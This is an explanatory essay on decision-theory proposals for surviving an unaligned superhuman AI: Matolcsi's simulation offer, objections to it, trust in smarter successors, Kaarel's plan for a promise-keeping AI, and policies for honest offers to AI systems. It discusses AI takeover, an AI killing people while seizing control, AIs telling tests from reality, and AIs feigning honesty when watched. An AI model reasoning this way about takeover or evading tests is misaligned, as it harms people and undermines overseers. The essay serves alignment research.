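Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replaces the threat with an offer. He assumes that some civilisations like ours will build a superhuman AI that shares their aims, and will then settle a large part of the universe. These civilisations simulate many societies that are about to build a superhuman AI, let an AI with other aims take over in each, and watch what it does. An AI passes if it prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves the humans alone, and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, while an AI that fails gets at most a server to run on.

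Suppose the AI wants as many real planets as possible and values each one equally. Let s be the probability that it is in one of these simulations. If it is real, it gives up one planet, the Earth, by sparing humanity. If it is simulated, it gains ten. On average, sparing humanity therefore gains it

10s − (1 − s) = 11s − 1

planets, which is positive when s is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the AI thinks it equally likely to be real or simulated, it expects to gain 4.5 planets.

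The value of s depends on what other civilisations do. Suppose that out of 100 civilisations like ours, 20 keep control of their AI and 80 lose it. If each of the 20 runs ten simulations, there are 200 simulated AIs and 80 real ones. An AI that can't tell which it is should then put s at 71%, and it expects to gain 6.9 planets by sparing humanity.

The same result follows from comparing totals. If every AI spares its humans, the winners pay out 2,000 planets and the real AIs give up 80. The winners could instead run one simulation each and pay 100 planets for it. That would reduce s to 20%, but the totals would be the same and sparing humanity would still be worthwhile. In general, if a share p of civilisations win, each winner pays out B planets in all, and sparing humanity costs a real AI c planets, the offer works when

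p × B > (1 − p) × c

Several commenters on Matolcsi's post therefore thought that the number of simulations was a distraction. They would describe the arrangement as *acausal trade*, in which parties who cannot communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict the other. Matolcsi accepts that the two descriptions are basically equivalent, but he still wants many simulations because the first AI to take over may not use the formula to calculate expected values, and it may be more willing to cooperate if it is probably in a simulation.

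An ordinary theory of rational choice is enough for the AI to accept the offer, because if it is simulated, its good behaviour causes the simulators to reward it. The same argument applies to a chooser in Newcomb's problem who may be the predictor's simulation, though she might not care what the real woman receives. That doubt doesn't arise here because the simulated AI gets the planets itself.

### What has to match

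Most of the cases so far used a simulated agent as evidence about a real one, but here nobody uses the simulated AI to forecast anything. The simulators never learn what a real AI did in some other world, and the real AI never sees the simulations. The simulated AI therefore doesn't have to be a copy of the real one, as long as an AI with the real one's evidence could be either in a simulation or in the real world.

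That condition is still demanding, because an AI's evidence includes what it knows about itself. If the simulators ran only AIs that wanted paperclips, an AI that wanted golden obelisks could conclude that it was real. The simulators would have to guess what kinds of AI take over in worlds they will never see. Nate Soares, who proposed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, objected that they would find this hard.

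Matolcsi replies that the simulators don't have to guess any particular AI's goals, because they can simulate the process by which civilisations build AIs and reward whichever AIs result. If 1% of real takeovers are by AIs that want obelisks, about 1% of the simulated ones will be too, and the comparison of totals will be the same for every kind of AI. The simulations do have to produce each kind in roughly the right proportion. If one kind appears only a fifth as often as it should, an offer of ten planets is worth as much to it as an offer of two would be if the proportion were right. A kind that never appears in the simulations has no reason to cooperate.

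The simulated world also has to be convincing. Matolcsi expects this to be easy for a very advanced civilisation, which could tamper with the AI's sensors and even its thoughts, or use real planets under an artificial sky if necessary. The If Anyone Builds It page argued that a sufficiently capable AI would eventually recognise the real world. Matolcsi tries to avoid this problem through timing. The AI has to rewrite its code before it is capable enough to find out where it is, and it fails if it investigates first. The clerk that behaved well until it saw certain proof that its task was real would therefore get nothing under these rules. *Message to Any Future AI*, which is addressed to such an AI, adds that simulations may contain further simulations, so an AI that had found its way out of one could still be inside another.

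Nelson's blog lists ways in which an AI might be immune to such arguments:

- It might destroy the world before it considers the possibility of a simulation.
- Its way of reasoning might wrongly rule that possibility out.
- Its programmers, sure that their own world is real, might have built in the assumption that the AI's world is real too.
- It might have evolved to act as if its world were real.
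- It might create many simulated copies of itself.
- It might care only about things outside any simulation, or refuse on principle to let anyone manipulate it.

Nelson thought the idea was unlikely to succeed but worth pursuing given the stakes. Matolcsi's version partly addresses the last item because it offers real planets. It also gives an AI less reason to refuse manipulation. An agent known to ignore threats gives others little reason to make them, but ignoring offers only forfeits possible gains.

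Lucius Bushnaq developed the point about copies in a comment on Matolcsi's post. After its victory, the AI could run far more simulations of young AIs than humans could, so any young AI would probably be in one of those. But if those simulations offer no reward, they don't change the comparison, because an AI in one of them gets the same outcome whatever it does. A young AI should therefore decide as if it were either real or in a human simulation. To reverse the result, the victorious AI would have to reward its copies for harming humans, and give up more than ten planets to save one. An AI that values all planets equally would not do that, but one that wants only to survive might, because it could promise survival to every copy using few resources. Matolcsi admits he doesn't know how to reason about that case.

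Even a successful offer would leave many people in danger. An AI racing to take control before a rival might kill millions of people if that improved its chances. Matolcsi would give a smaller reward to an AI that killed people during its takeover, but he expects the reduction to matter little to the AI compared with the chance of winning a universe.

### Whether anyone would pay

The offer depends on people who don't exist yet. They would have to spend planets on simulations after their own world was already safe, to benefit people in worlds they can never reach. They would be like the traveller who has to decide whether to pay the driver after being rescued from the desert.

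Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, argued in the discussion that nobody can make such a commitment today, because nothing people do now would bind their successors. He compared it to a child's vow to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi agreed that he could not bind anyone, but thought an adult might well keep such a vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his money, which is the scale of Matolcsi's request. Dai answered that small fractions seem unimportant to us partly because we run out of good uses for money. A future civilisation that wanted as much happiness as possible might never run out of uses for its resources, and would see every planet it gave away as a real loss.

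Matolcsi wants to commit himself because he expects his motives to change. He now fears for his family and friends, so he would gladly give ten planets to save one. If they all survive, he may no longer see the point of the trade. Buck Shlegeris, another commenter, advised him to promise only to think carefully about the scheme later, since such trades could be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands.

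An AI doesn't need to be certain that the winners will honour the offer, though. In the example above, the AI would give up 80 planets and the winners would give it 2,000 in return, so it gains on average if the chance that they honour the offer is above 4%. One commenter suggested that a young AI, which couldn't know what the winners would do either, might put that chance at 50%. Dai's objection therefore weakens the offer but doesn't defeat it. The objection would succeed if the AI could foresee that civilisations like ours lose interest once they are safe. Matolcsi published his post partly as evidence to the contrary, hoping that an AI would read it and conclude that people in other worlds had made similar plans.

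### How many winners there are

Soares had earlier criticised weaker versions of the idea. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, posted as So8res, he called it a common confusion to think that agents who follow decision theories like his are friendly to one another. Such an agent cooperates when it gains by doing so. Humans who want half the universe from it would have to offer more than half a universe in return, and they could not take that from what the AI had given them.

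Matolcsi asks the AI for one planet and offers it ten from worlds where humans won without its help, so these criticisms don't apply to him. Soares's reply in the comments is about p, the share of worlds where humans win. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the world into branches and every possible outcome happens in some branch. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance of winning because she doesn't know how hard it is to build a safe AI. But the difficulty is presumably the same in every branch. If building a safe AI is too hard for us, we lose in nearly all of them, so her 20% is a poor guide to the share of branches where we win.

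If victory takes 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds, it happens in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². Soares calculates that the winners could not obtain a single star for the losers even if they traded away all the matter they had.

Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt replied that the branches need not have split off recently. Greenblatt pointed out that small chance events some decades ago determined whether Soares was born. If Soares's work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by even one in ten billion, then chance events since that time can change the odds by at least that much, which is vastly more than one in 2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough starting from 50 years ago, since they could change who was born. His best guess was that they would not be enough starting from the present.

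He then pointed out that people in the earlier branches may have plenty of resources, but they would have a huge number of lost worlds to rescue, and fewer of those worlds would contain anyone they knew. They would also have to outbid other traders, such as an AI elsewhere that wanted staples and offered planets full of paperclips in exchange. He suspects that humans could save us only by giving up nearly everything they had, if at all, and that they would decide not to. He thinks aliens are more likely to trade for us, but that we could not count on them to treat us as we would wish.

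The formula's result depends heavily on p, the share of civilisations that win. Sparing the Earth's inhabitants could delay the AI's expansion into space, and the AI may lose more from that delay than from giving up the Earth itself. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, and thinks people would give up a ten-millionth to prevent our deaths. With those figures, the offer works if more than about 9% of civilisations win. If only one in a billion wins, each winner would have to give up ten times the reachable universe. Nobody can measure p, so the argument doesn't establish that an AI would spare us. Matolcsi concludes more modestly that it counts against being more than 80% sure that a hostile AI would kill everyone.

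### A successor that nobody can run

The AI in Matolcsi's scheme has to bind itself before it grows, and the simulators check afterwards, with the help of far more capable AIs, whether it did so properly. People today have no such help, and they can't simply run an AI in advance to see what it will do once it has become much more intelligent than they are. The program for that later AI may not exist yet, since the AI may design it itself. If it does exist, running it would create the very agent whose safety is in doubt, and people would still have to understand what they saw. They are in the same position as the predictor whose Newcomb agent had more computing power than it did, and which could forecast only by understanding the agent's decision rule.

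*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) discusses this problem. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor abstractly. Similarly, a chess player facing a grandmaster can't predict his moves, or she could play as well as he does, but she can predict that he will win.

Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work on agents that reason by formal proof. In a simple design, one part of the agent suggests actions, and it can be arbitrarily clever and opaque. A second part allows an action only if it comes with a proof that the action is safe. Someone who trusts the second part can conclude that whatever the agent does will be safe, without having to predict what the first part will suggest.

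An agent that builds a successor of this kind would like to reason in the same way, but Löb's theorem, which helped two FairBots cooperate, is an obstacle here. If the successor uses the same proof system as its parent, the parent can't conclude in general that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. It could conclude this only for actions it had already proved safe itself, which would require foreseeing them. The parent can trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation has a weaker system than the last. Researchers have found partial ways around this obstacle, but none is fully satisfactory.

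An agent can also fail by trusting its future versions too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button, on any day it likes. Each day it reasons that it can leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself, which will make sure the button gets pressed. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the agent never presses it.

If the obstacles could be overcome, abstract reasoning would show that every action of the successor had some property, such as safety by a stated definition, but not which actions the successor would take. The approach also requires a design that people can reason about. Today's language models have no part that allows an action only with a proof, so for them this work describes a goal but not a way to check whether it has been met.

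### A promise made in a closed world

The forum note *Honorable AI*, by a writer called Kaarel, suggests relying on the AI's word. The plan starts with an AI about as intelligent as a person, living in a simulated world that is closed off from ours. Its makers tell it about the outside world and propose a deal. It would prevent anyone from building another such AI for 1,000 years while disturbing human life as little as possible, and would then leave with half the universe. If it promises to do this, they release it and let it become as capable as it can. If it refuses, its life in the closed world goes on for some time. (In one version they make the offer to a copy. A refusal ends the copy, while the original carries on.)

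Here the simulated agent itself becomes the real one. Its makers use the closed world to find an AI that keeps promises. They would read what it has written about cases like the traveller in the desert, check whether it has kept its word, and look for private notes in which it decides to be honest. This works best if the AI doesn't suspect that anyone is watching. If it knew that outsiders were looking for an honourable AI, it would have a reason to pretend. Kaarel would discard worlds where the AI knows this, where possible.

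The plan assumes that the AI never lies and that it can make commitments, meaning it can turn itself into an agent that will do a certain thing and can tell whether the change has worked. When its makers ask for the promise, such an AI can truthfully say yes or no. If it prefers the deal to nothing, it has a reason to make the yes true, so it commits itself, says yes, and later does what it said. The makers only have to be right about these two traits in an AI at their own level, without forecasting what a vastly more capable AI will want.

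By the time the promise has to be kept, the AI responsible for it may share neither weights nor activations with the AI that made it, and perhaps only some of its memories. By most of the seven senses of "the same AI", it will be a different one. But for the plan to work, the later AI has to treat the promise as its own, which is closer to revealed identity. People manage this over shorter periods. A woman of sixty may keep a promise she made at twenty, although her opinions, her friends and most of her habits have changed.

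A promise might survive such changes better than a forecast would. An outsider's forecast depends on the AI continuing to work as it did when she studied it, but growth changes how the AI works. An AI that means to keep its promise can check each change beforehand and reject any that would stop it from keeping its word. It only has to look one step ahead each time, and it knows more about that step than any outsider could. Kaarel considers keeping a promise this way much easier than creating a new mind that is reliably kind to humans.

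Many small changes to the AI can still add up to a large departure from its promise. If the promise has a 99.9% chance of surviving each change, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 changes. At 99.999% per change, the chance is 99%. Kaarel expects that a randomly chosen person with quick ways to improve herself would do badly, and might end up regarding her family much as she had once regarded ants. The AI could also have to keep its promise for a very long time, perhaps millions of years of its own experience. Kaarel proposes choosing a careful AI and limiting how far it has to grow. A very able human mind that ran 100 times faster and could copy itself might be enough to stop other AI projects, and the promise could forbid further growth until that was done.

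A commenter raised a deeper objection. He argued that humans are honest fairly indiscriminately, perhaps because their minds are limited, but a smarter agent might be honest only with those who can tell whether it is lying, and humans could not tell. He imagined making a promise to aliens who eat their own children. Once wiser, he would check whether he ought to keep it, and might well break it to save the children. An AI might come to see its promise to us the same way.

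Kaarel thinks a smarter AI might start to deceive strangers it meets later, which would not harm us. Breaking its old promises would ruin the plan, but he considers that less likely. An agent also gains from being known to keep its word even to those who can't read its mind, because they will then make it offers. It may also suspect that our universe is a simulation whose makers are looking for someone trustworthy, which would give it a reason to keep its promise much like the one in Matolcsi's scheme.

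These replies make the plan more plausible, but Kaarel could not name anyone who he was more than 90% sure would make such a promise to aliens and then keep it. He would currently decline to make it himself, because he isn't sure he could turn himself into someone who would keep it. He also knows of no version of the plan that a company could complete before a competitor built a less trustworthy AI.

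Another commenter on *Honorable AI* doubts that people's writings about what they would do reveal much about their conduct. Tests of an AI's behaviour may be better evidence of whether it keeps its word than its essays are. Experimenters can put copies of an AI through thousands of strange new situations, each without any memory of the others, and check whether it generally does what it said it would. They can't test the promised act itself, which requires a world to take over. The models in Blandfort and Pawar's study would do poorly on such a test, since their forecasts of their own behaviour were almost useless. But the study didn't test commitments, which differ from forecasts because the agent can try to make them come true.

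### Making an honest offer believable

A deal also requires the AI to believe the humans. Laboratories routinely put AIs in invented situations to see what they do, so an AI that receives a remarkable offer has good reason to think it is in another test.

Suppose a company promises an AI a reward worth 10 if it reveals what it really wants, and the AI loses 1 by revealing this, whether or not the offer is genuine. It should accept if the offer has more than a 10% chance of being genuine. If the company has made 99 fake offers for every real one, the AI should refuse, although both sides would gain from the deal. Testers who want to know how an AI behaves in real life try to remove every difference between the test and reality, but a company that wants to make a deal needs a difference that the AI can recognise and that tests never imitate.

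In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden made three proposals for this. The first is that companies stop faking the kinds of offers they may later want to make sincerely, such as payment for information about an AI's aims or for help with safety research. The second is a special string of characters that companies use only with true statements. The third is to compensate an AI for any harm it suffers from helping humans, especially if someone deceived it. An AI that believed it would be compensated could act as if people were telling it the truth.

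Finnveden's list includes a situation in which a company tells an AI that a copy of it has already accepted a deal on behalf of them all, and asks it to do its part. If this is true, the copy's acceptance is good evidence that this AI would have accepted the same offer. It also gives the AI a reason to cooperate if the two want the same things and the payment depends on what every copy does. But a tester could easily invent such a message, and the AI cannot check it without some mark of honesty.

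Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. The company would promise not to deceive its models in any statement marked with a designated pair of tags. Only a few administrators could use the tags, and the company would filter the tags out of everything customers send to the model. It would also train its models to tell the real tags from imitations, log every use, and publish a quarterly report on whether it had followed the rules. The draft allows two exceptions. Texts used in the first stage of training may contain the tags alongside falsehoods, because people will write about the tags on the internet. The company may also test some models with false tagged statements, but only after it has taught those models not to rely on the tags.

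An AI could suspect that the policy is part of a test. Forethought hopes that a long public record would help. If companies adopt such policies early, people will discuss them, complain about violations and argue over whether the promises are worth anything. A company would find this record hard to fake convincingly, and the draft policy forbids it to remove embarrassing examples from the training data. Cryptography offers limited help. Redwood Research knows of no way for a language model to verify a secret key without relying on tools that someone could have tampered with.

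The promise of compensation depends on what people decide much later, which is the weakness Dai found in Matolcsi's offer. But a company can make payment possible by keeping records now. Under the draft, it would save the weights of every model it releases, unless the model asks it not to, and the conversations in which it deceived a model. Later generations could then find out who had helped them and what the helpers had lost by it. They would still have to choose to pay, since the draft states only an intention to do so. The draft is a rough proposal that took its writers a few days, and it leaves open what counts as an individual AI that could be owed anything.

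A company that adopted the policy could also no longer make false tagged offers to test how a model that trusts the tags would respond, because a single such deception would give later models a reason to doubt every tagged statement. It could still ask the model questions to check that it understands the policy. It could also make small tagged offers and honour them, which would show how the model responds when it has reason to believe what it reads.
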